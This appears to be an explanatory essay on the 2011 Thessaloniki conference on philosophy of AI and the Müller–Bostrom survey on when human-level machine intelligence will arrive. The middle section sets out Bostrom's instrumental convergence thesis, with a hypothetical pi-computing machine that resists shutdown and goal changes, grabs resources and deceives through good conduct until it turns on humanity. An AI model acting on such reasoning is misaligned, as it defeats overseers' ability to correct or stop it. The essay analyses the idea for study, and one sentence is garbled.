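# The 2011 Thessaloniki conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and the Müller–Bostrom expert survey

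## What was PT-AI 2011, and who took part?

The first conference on the Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence (PT-AI 2011) took place on 3 and 4 October 2011 at Anatolia College in Thessaloniki, Greece. Its organiser, the philosopher Vincent C. Müller, wanted to bring together philosophers who argue about whether machines can think and AI researchers who have their own theories about what they are building. A year later, he and Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who had spoken in Thessaloniki, polled the participants and three other groups. They asked when machines would match people in most professions, how soon far more capable machines would follow, and whether the result would be good for humanity.

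### The subject in 2011

Classical AI tries to produce intelligence by having a computer manipulate symbols that represent the world. It was based on a theory of the mind that Müller (2012) summarised in his *Introduction* to the journal issue that came out of the conference. The theory holds that cognition is computation over representations, which are things inside a system that stand for something else. If this is right, the computation can run on a chip as well as in a brain, and explaining thinking is a large step towards designing a thinking machine. This is largely why philosophers took an interest in AI.

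AI's best-known critics were also philosophers. Hubert Dreyfus of Berkeley had argued since 1972 that people handle situations through skill, and that no set of facts and rules can replace it. In 1980, John Searle used a thought experiment, the Chinese room, to argue that running a program is never enough for understanding. Meanwhile, researchers in robotics and cognitive science had developed a rival approach based on embodiment, the view that intelligence depends on having a body that acts in an environment.

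Müller thought that most of the assumptions of the classical view were under threat by the time of the conference, but he saw no agreed successor. He listed eleven candidates, among them behavioural robotics, statistical methods and dynamical systems. The list also included neural networks, which have since taken over the field.

Academics were only then becoming able to discuss superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, without embarrassment. In *Report for “The Reasoner”*, written two weeks after the event, Müller (2011) noted "a move towards respectability" for talk of the singularity, the supposed moment when machines overtake human intelligence. In the 2012 introduction he called the notion "now acceptable". Terms were still loosely defined, and when he mentioned "human-level AI" there, he added "whatever that means" in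 brackets. For the survey, he and Bostrom needed a more precise term and chose high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they defined as a machine that equals or outdoes a typical person in most professions. Later surveys define HLMI differently, so comparing their figures with his and Bostrom's requires care.

### The event

At the time, Müller was professor of philosophy at ACT, the university-level part of Anatolia College, and James Martin Fellow at Oxford. In PT-AI's *Call for Papers* (2011), he wrote that the agenda for the coming years was "in the air" and that the conference would try to set it. He insisted that AI researchers had to be central to the effort. The conference's home page, PT-AI (2011), lists support from EUCog, a European network of researchers on cognitive systems that Müller coordinated, and from Oxford's Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology. Four learned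 societies were academic sponsors. Three were associations of AI researchers or computer scientists, and the fourth was the International Association of Philosophy and Computing.

Authors had until 8 August to submit an anonymous abstract of 500 to 1,000 words and could expect a decision by the end of that month. Müller described the double-blind review as rigorous. It can only have applied to the contributed talks, since the call already named the keynote and invited speakers. One published abstract, by Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, still has blanks where their laboratory and funder should be named. The group involved was still fairly small, with 16 of the 30 programme committee members also appearing on the programme.

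PT-AI's *Program* (2011), the published schedule with abstracts, lists three keynotes, ten invited talks and 39 shorter section talks. Müller gave the total, 52, as the number of speakers, but it is the number of talks. Joscha Bach and Roman Yampolskiy each had two slots, as did two pairs of co-authors. The schedule names 60 different people, including all co-authors.

Dreyfus opened the Monday with a talk titled "Are we there yet? And is it what we expected?" Rolf Pfeifer, a roboticist from Zurich, gave the evening lecture on embodiment, and James Moor, a philosopher from Dartmouth College, closed the Tuesday with a talk on robot ethics. Apart from the keynotes, talks ran in two or three rooms at once, so nobody could hear more than 21 of the 52. Bostrom's talk on how to control a superintelligence was at the same time as Matthias Scheutz's on whether robots have minds, so many of the people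 Bostrom later polled may never have heard him speak.

PT-AI 2011 had 88 registered participants, according to Müller and Bostrom's paper on their survey. About 15 of them came from a workshop on the Web and philosophy, held at the college the day after the main conference. They were counted because anyone attending the workshop also had to register with PT-AI, according to PT-AI's *Workshops* (2011). That leaves about 73 people at the main conference. If all the talks went ahead, at least 48 different people gave one, so roughly two thirds of those at the main conference presented work on the philosophy or theory of AI.

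A third of the participants came from outside Europe, as did six of the 13 keynote and invited speakers, with five from North America and one from Israel. Most of the others worked at European universities, including those in Skövde, Sweden, and the Balearic Islands.

### What they talked about

Most of the talks were about the nature of thinking, and about whether computation could account for it.

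Oron Shagrir of the Hebrew University examined the philosopher David Chalmers's claim that the right computational structure is enough for having a mind. Critics had long objected that nearly every physical system carries out nearly every computation, so rocks and chairs would have minds too. Chalmers had replied with a stricter account of what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation, and Shagrir accepted this reply. But he argued that even on the stricter account, a single system could carry out two different computations at the same time, each sufficient for a mind. The system would then have two minds, which he thought made Chalmers's claim less plausible.

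Several speakers criticized prevailing ideas about representation. Mark Bickhard of Lehigh University held that no existing account of it was viable and offered his own, based on pragmatism. Antoni Gomila criticized a famous argument for classical AI, which holds that only language-like symbols in the head could explain why thought is systematic. For example, someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Defenders of neural networks had usually tried to show that networks could be systematic too, but Gomila denied the premise that thought is systematic. He said the evidence for systematic thought comes from creatures that have language, and nobody has found it in infants before speech or in other primates. If he is right, language adds symbols late, on top of a more basic kind of cognition tied to perception and movement, and classical AI was wrong to start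 with symbols. David Davenport reached a partly similar conclusion from an engineering perspective, arguing that networks best explained human-level cognition and that the ordinary digital computer might be a relic in fifty years.

The evening keynote and many of the section talks were about embodiment, but the idea also drew criticism. Aaron Sloman of Birmingham complained that its supporters had focused on moment-to-moment control of the body, which may be all a microbe needs, and had neglected the ability to think about the past, distant places and what might happen. He thought mathematics had its roots in that ability. Bach warned that the most radical version of embodiment could damage cognitive science as behaviourism had damaged psychology.

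Anthony Morse's talk seems to me-too enthusiasts the most awkward of these, because he was sympathetic to embodiment.

He started from the idea that to perceive an object is to predict how one's sensations would change under various actions. A chair is something one could sit on, push or walk around. But a robot could imagine endlessly many actions, and it has to know which ones are worth trying before it knows what the object is. This is a form of the frame problem, the difficulty of getting a machine to pick out what is relevant in a changing situation. Dreyfus had long used this problem to argue against classical AI, and Morse found that it affects embodied AI too. He proposed a compromise in which a quick look at simple visual features suggests a few rough movements, and these narrow down what to look for next.

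The invited speakers were surprisingly hopeful about consciousness. Kevin O'Regan, of the French research organisation CNRS, proposed redefining a feeling as a way of interacting with the world. Under that definition, he saw no obstacle to building a robot that feels. This will not persuade anyone who thinks the definition leaves out what was puzzling about feelings. Ron Chrisley of Sussex was more cautious and suggested building systems that are more and more like conscious ones, hoping the work would improve our concepts enough for us to ask better questions.

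The conference also held sessions on the field's two classic thought experiments. One was Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether it could pass for a person in conversation. Tarek Besold wanted to break this test into at least four smaller ones, for understanding language, producing it, reasoning as people do, and creativity. Turing had also predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Istvan Berkeley searched the Web and Google Books for such phrases and concluded that this had come true. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu pointed out that the other half of Turing's forecast had failed, since nobody could build a machine that conversed even as well as a bright toddler. That was a fair remark in 2011, but language models have since made it obsolete.

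Searle's Chinese room has a man inside who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. He manipulates the symbols correctly without understanding them. Searle concluded that a program, which also only manipulates symbols, cannot understand anything either. A common reply is to put the program in a robot, so that its symbols connect with the world. Slawomir Nasuto and Mark Bishop answered that a modern car with sensors and an on-board computer would then have mental states too. In their variation on the thought experiment, the man is locked in the room. He can discuss his correspondents' affairs in perfect Chinese, but he cannot tell them that he is hungry, and he starves. In their view, the program lacks any connection with the needs of a living body. But they also denied that "animats", robots controlled by cultures of living nerve cells, understand anything, so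 they did not think living tissue alone was enough for understanding.

Ethics and the future of AI took up a smaller part of the schedule. Judging by their titles and abstracts, four of the 52 talks dealt with the dangers of superintelligent machines: Bostrom's, one by Stuart Armstrong and both of Yampolskiy's.

### Müller's two camps

Looking back, Müller divided the field into two camps. The first holds that intelligence requires certain mental properties, and asks whether and how an artificial system could have them. For this camp, AI and cognitive science are the same enterprise. The second aims for more intelligent behaviour rather than mental properties, so its work is at most loosely connected to cognitive science. Müller wrote that most of the discussion in Thessaloniki belonged to the first camp, whereas the second dominates technical AI meetings.

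The sorting is rough. Müller put Pfeifer in both camps, and he placed Scheutz among those who do without mental properties, although Scheutz's abstract calls for testable criteria for when a machine has mental states. In the 2012 introduction, Müller replaced this scheme with three directions: a return to the old dream of general intelligence, the embodied rejection of classical AI, and approaches that borrow from neuroscience or systems theory.

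Still, the two camps help in reading the survey. HLMI is defined by the ability to do jobs, so a machine could qualify without understanding or feeling anything. Müller and Bostrom were therefore asking the behaviour camp's question of a group that had spent most of its two days on the other camp's concerns. Someone persuaded by the Chinese room argument could consistently expect HLMI soon, but anyone who thinks competent work requires a living body or real understanding would have to expect it much later or never.

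Müller asked the invited speakers to stay on after the last keynote for a small symposium on Tuesday evening about what the field's agenda now was. When he announced the symposium, he called his earlier sentence about setting an agenda "somewhat optimistic".

### What came of it

Müller had planned to publish the invited papers in a double issue of *Minds and Machines*. The May 2012 issue has five of them, by Dreyfus, Bostrom, O'Regan, Shagrir, and Gomila with two co-authors. Reviewers read the section talks a second time as full papers, and 30 of the 39 went into the Springer volume *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller 2012). Of these, 15 are under cognition, eight under computation and method, and seven under ethics and society, including all three section talks on the dangers of superintelligence.

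The call for papers had also mentioned plans for an international association. A Society for the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence now holds the conferences, and its *6th Conference on “Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence” (PhAI 2025)* (2025) lists earlier meetings in Oxford in 2013, Leeds in 2017, Gothenburg in 2021 and Erlangen in 2023. The Oxford meeting, held on 21 and 22 September 2013 according to dblp's *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence (PT-AI)*, led to the volume in which Müller and Bostrom published their survey. The sixth conference met in Amsterdam on 23 and 24 October 2025, and the PT-AI site's menu already lists PhAI 2027.

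The topics have changed with the technology. The Amsterdam programme, PhAI (2025), began with a keynote on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Later talks covered how deep learning systems recall information and whether language models have mental states that represent the world, a question that would have been familiar to Bickhard and Gomila.

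## What did the speakers argue about superintelligence and its dangers?

Bostrom, Armstrong and the University of Louisville computer scientist Yampolskiy gave the only four talks that dealt directly with the dangers of superintelligent machines. Armstrong's was about a superintelligence that can only answer questions, which he thought might be barely safer than an unrestricted one. Two of the three keynotes touched on the subject indirectly. Dreyfus doubted that AI was on its way to superintelligence, and Moor defended early work on robot ethics.

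The basic worry goes back to a 1965 argument by the statistician I. J. Good. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good pointed out, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Its successor would be better still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers (2010), whom both Dreyfus and Bostrom cite, examined the argument at length in *The Singularity*.

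### Dreyfus and the first step

Dreyfus, who later refused to answer the survey, had been criticising AI for more than 45 years. According to *Dreyfus on the “Fringe”*, he said in 1965 that researchers could do nothing "directly" towards human-like machines and should aim for a partnership in which computers do what they do best.

Müller reported that Hubert Dreyfus warned in Thessaloniki against the "first step fallacy", in which people take a successful first step and conclude that the remaining steps lie straight ahead and are feasible. The term came from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Melanie Mitchell discusses the fallacy in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) and quotes Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

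The comparison works because a monkey climbing a tree does get nearer the moon. It keeps getting nearer until the tree runs out, and nothing about the lower branches shows where that will happen. In the paper that followed his keynote, Dreyfus argued that calling something a first step assumes a successful last one. If nobody knows whether AI is possible, he wrote, it makes no sense to claim incremental progress towards it.

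Dreyfus and Dreyfus recount that in the 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, working at the RAND Corporation, concluded that the strings of bits in a computer could stand for anything. Newell and Simon's programs solved puzzles and played games, and in *Why Symbolic AI Failed* (1998) Dreyfus granted that such programs could display aspects of intelligence. But the next steps required common sense, the vast and mostly unspoken knowledge that people use in everyday situations.

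Researchers at MIT then tried "micro-worlds", small artificial domains such as a table of toy blocks. They hoped to enlarge these until they approached the real world. But in a micro-world the programmer has already decided what is relevant, and Dreyfus (2007) argued in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* that this left out the hard part. Marvin Minsky proposed "frames", descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, that would tell a program which facts matter. But to pick the right frame, the program must first recognise the situation, which requires knowing which facts matter. It would need another frame to choose the first one, and so on indefinitely.

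In his Cyc project, Douglas Lenat tried to supply common sense by having people write it down fact by fact. Rodney Brooks instead gave up on detailed internal models of the world. He built insect-like robots and then moved on to Cog, a humanoid robot on which the philosopher Daniel Dennett collaborated. Dreyfus complained that nobody connected with Cog had published an explanation of its failure. Brooks shared much of Dreyfus's criticism of classical AI, so Cog's failure suggests that early progress with embodied robots could also lead nowhere.

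Dreyfus saw the excitement about the singularity as the latest case. He thought it expressed a religious wish to escape the body and death, and he recommended that people accept being finite. That may be true of some enthusiasts, but their motives don't affect whether they are right.

The argument from past failures is also limited. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Seymour Papert of MIT objected that failing to imagine an algorithm does not show that none exists. Likewise, the failure of four approaches does not rule out a fifth that works. At the conference, Anders Sandberg discussed copying a human brain into a computer, piece by piece. He claimed that this approach, unlike most of AI, has a well-defined goal, so researchers can tell roughly how far away they are. But he conceded that it might fail if there is no level below which a model of the brain can safely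 leave out detail.

Language models have since learned a great deal of common sense from text, without a body or a list of facts, so the obstacle Dreyfus thought decisive has largely been overcome. But his logical point still holds, since a run of successes doesn't guarantee that the next step is of the same kind.

### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom's talk was titled "Superintelligence: The Control Problem", and the schedule has no abstract for it. His paper in the conference's journal issue has a different focus, so it may not reflect what he said in the talk. In that paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) asks what a superintelligence would be motivated to do and says little about how to control it.

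Bostrom begins with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and by intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. If a machine's only final goal were to calculate the decimals of pi, better planning would make it better at calculating them but would give it no reason to adopt a different final goal. Bostrom pictures intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph, on which nearly every point is a possible agent.

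He says "nearly" because a very stupid system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent one that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom argues that a brilliant machine might go on calculating pi forever, even if it realised that this was pointless. His first reason draws on David Hume, who thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. But the thesis doesn't depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, the machine's desire to calculate pi might be strong enough to override them, or the machine might become extremely intelligent without ever forming them. It might also be so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires.

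Bostrom borrows another case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on whether it is, because the man could still plan his life very well, for example by scheduling every painful appointment on a Tuesday. In the same way, a machine could lack the ability to grasp moral truths and still be very good at achieving its goals.

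The thesis concerns only what is possible, so it doesn't imply that a superintelligence would probably have a strange goal. Bostrom adds that a pi-calculating machine would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. This claim makes the thesis much more alarming, but he gives very little argument for it.

His second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, because these are useful for almost any final goal. He credits Stephen Omohundro with the pioneering work on the idea but rejects Omohundro's term "drives", because people can have good reasons to do something, such as filling out a tax return, without having a drive to do it.

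A superintelligent pi machine would calculate more decimals if it were still running next year, so it would have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, even if it had no fear of death. It would also calculate more if pi were still its goal next year, so it would have a reason to stop its programmers from changing that goal. Bostrom thinks this second reason may be more basic for software, because a program can copy itself and any copy with the same goal will carry on the work.

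The machine would also produce more decimals of pi if it knew more, thought better or had faster hardware. All of this takes matter and energy, and the machine can always use more, because pi has no last decimal. If its goal were instead to make paperclips or count grains of sand, it would have much the same reasons to survive, improve itself and acquire resources.

People matter to the machine only as obstacles or materials, since they might turn it off and their bodies contain atoms it could use. It will cooperate with them while that yields more decimals. If it comes to expect more decimals from destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". Its good conduct before then would therefore be weak evidence about its goal.

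Bostrom thinks even an impatient machine would keep expanding indefinitely. Suppose it discounts the future, so that something t years away counts for only dᵗ of its full value, where d is less than 1. Sending out a probe in year t uses resources worth c and brings in resources worth v. Today, the machine values these at dᵗc and dᵗv. Both shrink towards zero at the same rate, so if v is sufficiently larger than c, the probe remains worth sending.

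Bostrom makes a similar case about modest goals. A machine whose goal is to have exactly 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it has 32. But this only follows if checking has no drawback that matters to the machine and it has nothing better to do. So by his own account, even a small drawback of this kind could eventually make it stop.

Another exception is that an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that others will trust it. More intelligence also isn't always worth the resources it uses. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, settles there permanently and digests part of its own brain. An agent with powerful rivals, or without efficient technology, may find that acquiring resources isn't worth the effort. Even where the thesis applies, it predicts only what a superintelligence will aim for, not how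 it will act.

### How well do the theses stand up?

Bostrom's two theses describe what a superintelligent agent would be like if one existed. They don't predict that one will exist, so Dreyfus's fallacy, which is a mistake about forecasting, doesn't apply to them. Someone could accept both theses while believing that AI had made no progress at all by 2011. Dreyfus's point does affect how much attention the theses deserve, because a superintelligent machine is a danger only if it can exist. But Bostrom's case for studying the danger requires only a modest chance that such a machine will exist. Sandberg made the same point about copied brains. He thought their effects could be so large that even a low probability merited investigation.

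Dreyfus had a deeper view, separate from the fallacy, that does conflict with orthogonality. In his 2007 paper, he suggested that a machine could pick out what matters in a human situation only if it had something very like a human body, with human needs and desires. If so, human-like intelligence would bring human-like goals, and a brilliant pi machine would be impossible. Bostrom could reply that a machine may be powerful without seeing the world as people do. The success of language models, which have no bodies, also counts against Dreyfus's view.

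In a section talk at PT-AI, Claudius Gros said that maximising a single measure of success works well in chess, but he doubted that anyone could formulate such a measure for a universal intelligence. He expected advanced machines to use artificial emotions to guide their behaviour instead. If he is right, the single-goal pi machine is a poor model of what engineers will build. The danger would remain, though, because an agent with emotions can also want to survive and acquire resources.

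A decade after the conference, Müller and the philosopher Michael Cannon raised a more fundamental objection in the journal *Ratio*. They argued that the usual case for existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future, uses "intelligence" in two senses. In the premise that AI will surpass human intelligence and escape human control, they said, the word has to mean the general intelligence that people have, only more of it. In the other premise, the orthogonality thesis, it means only skill at finding means to given ends.

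People can also ask whether their goals are worth pursuing. If the pi machine has general intelligence, it can ask whether computing pi is worthwhile, and it is no longer obvious that it would keep whatever goal it started with. If it has only instrumental intelligence, the orthogonality thesis is unaffected, but someone still has to show that such a machine could outwit humanity at everything that matters. Müller and Cannon concluded that the two premises can't be combined as they stand.

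Bostrom's 2012 paper contains the beginnings of a reply. He chose the instrumental notion of intelligence to predict what powerful systems would do, whether or not philosophers would call them fully rational. He could use this notion in both premises, but he would then have to show that skill at prediction and planning is enough for designing better machines, manipulating people and evading control. That seems plausible, since all of these involve finding means to ends. The ability to question a goal also doesn't ensure that a machine will give it up. If the pi machine evaluates whether to keep calculating pi, its only criterion may be how many decimals each option would produce. Still, the objection shows that a machine's ability to reflect on its goals needs more discussion than Bostrom gave it.

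### Yampolskiy, Moor and machine ethics

Yampolskiy's first talk was about what he called the Singularity Paradox. *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (Yampolskiy, 2012) describes it as the fear that superintelligent machines will be "too dumb to possess commonsense". For example, a machine ordered to make all people happy could kill everyone, since nobody would then be unhappy. It could also perform lobotomies, surgically fix smiles on people's faces or give everyone a daily mixture of drugs. The machine would pick whichever method was fastest or cheapest.

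Bostrom's distinction between intelligence and goals resolves most of the paradox. The machine might understand exactly what people meant by the order but have no motive to do what they meant, in which case teaching it common sense wouldn't help.

In his second talk, *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, Yampolskiy criticized machine ethics, the attempt to build machines that make ethical decisions. He argued that people disagree about ethics, so no single code could satisfy everyone. He also argued that a machine only as moral as people are would sometimes behave immorally, which he thought unacceptable in something people design. He opposed giving machines rights. He wanted a science of safety engineering to replace machine ethics, and he challenged researchers to develop systems that can prove they are safe, even under recursive self-improvement.

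Recursive self-improvement means that a machine rewrites its own program, the improved version rewrites it again, and so on. Testing the first version provides little evidence about the hundredth. A proof of safety would have to show that the first version is safe and that every safe version produces only safe successors. It would then follow that all versions are safe, however many there are. This standard is so high because failures of general AI could be far worse than ordinary software failures, a contrast Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) later drew in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*.

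A proof of safety needs a definition of "safe". Yampolskiy's own example of a machine that fixes smiles on people's faces shows the danger, because the machine could provably satisfy a careless definition of happiness. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox reformulated the challenge as building systems with human-friendly values that they provably keep as they improve themselves. This is closer to what one would want, but someone still has to say what those values are.

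Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, argued that people would need a machine ethics to get through an intelligence explosion. They recommended basing it on ideal preferences, roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Yampolskiy and Fox proposed safety engineering as a replacement for machine ethics, but they also wanted machines to promote what humans value, so the two papers disagreed less than their titles suggest.

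Max Tegmark and Omohundro returned to the demand for proof in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They wanted to build the checks into the surrounding infrastructure, so that chips would not run AI programs without a safety certificate and DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety. By then Yampolskiy had grown more pessimistic. His *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argued that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled, which casts doubt on whether anyone could fully meet his original challenge.

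Moor's closing keynote supported machine ethics. He warned of a "last step fallacy", which Müller summarised as the mirror image of Dreyfus's. People commit it when they conclude that nobody should take the first step towards robot ethics because nobody knows whether fully responsible artificial agents will ever exist. A hospital robot that keeps patients' records private, for example, is useful even if no robot ever becomes a moral agent. Dreyfus and Moor can both be right, since a first step may be worth taking for its own sake even if it doesn't guarantee that the last step will follow.

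Müller does not connect Moor's warning with Yampolskiy. The warning doesn't really answer Yampolskiy's complaint, since he didn't want fully ethical machines even if they were possible. Moor's reasoning supports safety engineering, because uncertainty about whether superintelligence will ever arrive is no better a reason for putting off work on its dangers.

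## How was the survey done, and what did each group answer?

In November 2012, a year after the conference, Müller and Bostrom began asking people how likely they thought advanced machine intelligence was and when they expected it. Some people feared superintelligence would arrive within a few decades, while others dismissed it as science fiction. Müller and Bostrom (2016) write in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that they wanted to find out how opinion was distributed.

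Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people in four groups. For the PT-AI group, they wrote to everyone who had registered for the 2011 conference. The AGI group came from two Oxford meetings in December 2012 on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities rather than skill at a single task. Müller and Bostrom had organised one meeting and hosted the other. They announced the poll at the meetings and sent it out about ten days later. In April 2013 they invited members of EETN, the Greek AI association, which admits only published researchers. For the TOP100 group, in May 2013, they took the 100 most cited AI authors from Microsoft Academic Search, replaced those who had died, and searched the Web for email addresses.

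Müller and Bostrom describe the PT-AI participants as mostly theorists, often critical of claims that progress in AI would be easy. The AGI participants believed that researchers should again aim directly at general intelligence, and the vast majority did technical work. The TOP100 also worked mostly on technical AI. They were older than the average academic, and many were in the United States.

Invitees outside EETN each received a personal link by email, which made it very hard for anyone uninvited to answer. People who didn't respond got reminders after 10 and 20 days. Müller and Bostrom couldn't obtain the addresses of individual EETN members, so they sent the request and the reminders to the association's mailing list. To get more responses, they kept the form short, with four questions about AI and three about the respondent.

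### Who answered

Of the 88 PT-AI participants, 43 responded (49%), as did 72 of the 111 AGI participants (65%), 26 of about 250 EETN members (10%) and 29 of the TOP100 (29%). The PT-AI rate was probably higher among people who had attended the main conference since, according to Müller and Bostrom, some of the roughly 15 people who had come for the workshop on the Web didn't respond. If none of those 15 did, the rate for the main conference was about 59%.

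The groups gave 170 responses in total. The two conference groups supplied 115 of these, or 68%. The AGI group supplied 42% of all responses, and the TOP100 group 17%. Results for "all respondents" therefore mainly reflect the answers of people who had been to a meeting that Müller or Bostrom organised or hosted.

Müller and Bostrom sent only one questionnaire to anyone they knew to be in two groups but counted the response in both, so the 170 responses came from fewer than 170 people. They don't report how often this happened. EETN members did not receive personal survey links, so overlaps with that group would have been hard to detect.

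Computer science was the main discipline in 107 of the responses, philosophy in 20, and psychology or cognitive science in 14. Even if all 20 responses from philosophers belonged to the PT-AI group, they would be less than half of its 43 responses. On a scale from 0 to 9, respondents rated their expertise on the survey's questions at 5.85 on average, and their expertise in technical AI work at 6.26.

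### What counted as HLMI

Müller and Bostrom coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) because they saw problems with the existing terms. They thought that "singularity" or "artificial general intelligence" would associate the poll with particular groups or opinions. "Human-level intelligence" was hard to define, and some people objected to it. They therefore defined HLMI by what a machine can do: carry out "most human professions" at least as well as "a typical human". They expected that such a machine would very likely also pass the Turing test.

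One expert replied that they couldn't say what a typical human was, but eventually agreed to take part. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained "most", which could mean most of the professions that exist or the professions in which most people work. A machine that could drive, serve in shops and do routine office work might be able to do the jobs of a large share of the workforce, but only a few of the professions that exist.

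Some respondents also questioned the definition of HLMI. Pfeifer, who had given the evening keynote in Thessaloniki, wrote in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, "I'm not sure what the phrase 'most human professions' means." He added that the professions would have changed completely by the time anything like HLMI existed. Caspar Bowden wondered whether the definition required a robot body, since a program could be an accountant but not a tennis player.

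An anonymous respondent asked whether a system built specifically for one profession would qualify, or whether the machine had to learn professions as people do. If such systems counted, the respondent thought the target might already have been reached. Another thought that a bundle of specialised programs might satisfy the definition without being generally intelligent. People who read the definition differently could therefore give very different dates even if they expected the same technological progress.

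### When did they expect it?

Müller and Bostrom first asked respondents to choose the research approaches most likely to lead to HLMI, so that respondents would think about what it involved. They then asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that HLMI existed. Respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick "never", and had to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption.

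The table gives the median for each group, which is the middle answer when all the answers are in order.

| Chance of HLMI | PT-AI | AGI | EETN | TOP100 | All responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2023 | 2022 | 2020 | 2024 | 2022 |
| 50% | 2048 | 2040 | 2050 | 2050 | 2040 |
| 90% | 2080 | 2065 | 2093 | 2070 | 2075 |

Despite their reputation as critics, the PT-AI respondents gave nearly the same date for a 50% chance of HLMI as the most cited researchers (TOP100). Their date for a 90% chance was ten years later than the TOP100's. The AGI group gave the earliest dates for both 50% and 90%. EETN gave the earliest date for a 10% chance and the latest for a 90% chance, though with only 26 responses, a few different answers could have changed that.

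The pooled date for an even chance, 2040, matches the AGI group's date and is eight to ten years earlier than the other three groups' dates. This is probably because the AGI group was the largest and many people chose the round number 2040. The often-quoted 2040 is therefore a poor guide to what the Thessaloniki conference participants thought. Müller and Bostrom's abstract gives a range of 2040 to 2050, which covers all four groups.

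These medians are easy to misread. A *Reason* magazine review of a book by Bostrom stated that about 10% of AI researchers expected human-level machines within ten years. In a forum thread about the review, *Will superintelligent machines destroy humanity*, one commenter suspected a misunderstanding. Half the respondents had given HLMI a 10% chance by 2022, which doesn't mean that 10% of them expected it by then. Another commenter found from the paper's graph that roughly one respondent in ten had given it a 50% chance by about 2020, so the reviewer may have been nearly right by accident.

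The means are much later than the medians. For the 10%, 50% and 90% dates, they are 2043, 2092 and 2247 in the PT-AI group, and 2036, 2081 and 2183 across all responses. Respondents could choose a year thousands of years away but none before 2012, so a single late answer can raise the mean considerably. If one of 43 people changed a 90% date from 2100 to 5000, the mean would rise by 2,900 ÷ 43, or about 67 years, while a median of 2080 would stay the same. The medians therefore describe the typical respondent better.

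The medians and means don't account well for people who ticked "never". Two responses had "never" for the 10% chance, seven for the 50% chance and 28 for the 90% chance. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of what they call "the averages". They had to leave them out of the means because "never" isn't a number, but they could have kept them in the medians by treating "never" as later than any year. They don't make clear whether they did.

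If they didn't, the pooled 90% date of 2075 is the median of only 142 responses, assuming that everyone else gave a year. Half of 142 is 71, which is about 42% of the 170 respondents. So about 42% of all respondents, not half, would have seen a 90% chance of HLMI by 2075. The year for half of them would be later, but the published tables don't give enough information to calculate it. The date for an even chance is less affected, because leaving out seven responses only lowers the share from 50% to about 48%.

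The effect on the PT-AI group could be larger or smaller, since Müller and Bostrom give the number of "never" answers only for the whole sample. The individual answers would show which. Müller and Bostrom promised to put the raw data online, but in November 2026 the page meant for it, PT-AI's *AI polls*, had only a reference to the paper.

At least one PT-AI speaker, Mark Bishop, wrote that he had to answer "never" on the date of HLMI and "zero" on the chance of superintelligence. He had argued in Thessaloniki that programs understand nothing. He could imagine machines matching people in separate, narrowly specified professions, but he thought that mastering most professions at once would take a broader understanding that no algorithm could have. If he gave those answers on the survey form, his "never" had no effect on the mean dates and perhaps none on the medians.

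### How soon after HLMI would superintelligence follow?

Müller and Bostrom next asked people to suppose that HLMI existed, and to say how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and how likely within 30. They treated such machines as superintelligent, although their definition of superintelligence is stricter and covers virtually all domains of interest.

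Few people expected a sudden jump. The median probability for two years was 10% in the PT-AI group, 15% in the AGI group, and 5% in both EETN and the TOP100. For 30 years, the groups were further apart:

- PT-AI: 60%
- AGI: 90%
- EETN: 55%
- TOP100: 50%

The pooled median probability of superintelligence was 10% within two years of HLMI and 75% within 30 years. The 75% is well above the median of every group except AGI. In their abstract, Müller and Bostrom write that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI. This fits the AGI group's answers, but the most cited researchers' median answer was 50%. The pooled mean for 30 years was 62%, lower than the median because an answer of 0% pulls the mean down more than an answer of 100% pulls it up.

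Some of the low answers may have had nothing to do with the speed of progress after HLMI. Tom Ziemke complained in his comment that people who didn't believe in HLMI had to assume it existed, which he thought would make the answers very hard to interpret. Bishop's "zero", for example, apparently came from his doubt that HLMI was possible, but in the results it looks the same as an answer from someone who thinks machines would reach the human level and stay there for decades.

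### Would it be good for humanity?

Yampolskiy considered the date of HLMI irrelevant. "What we need to worry about is the impact," he wrote in his comment.

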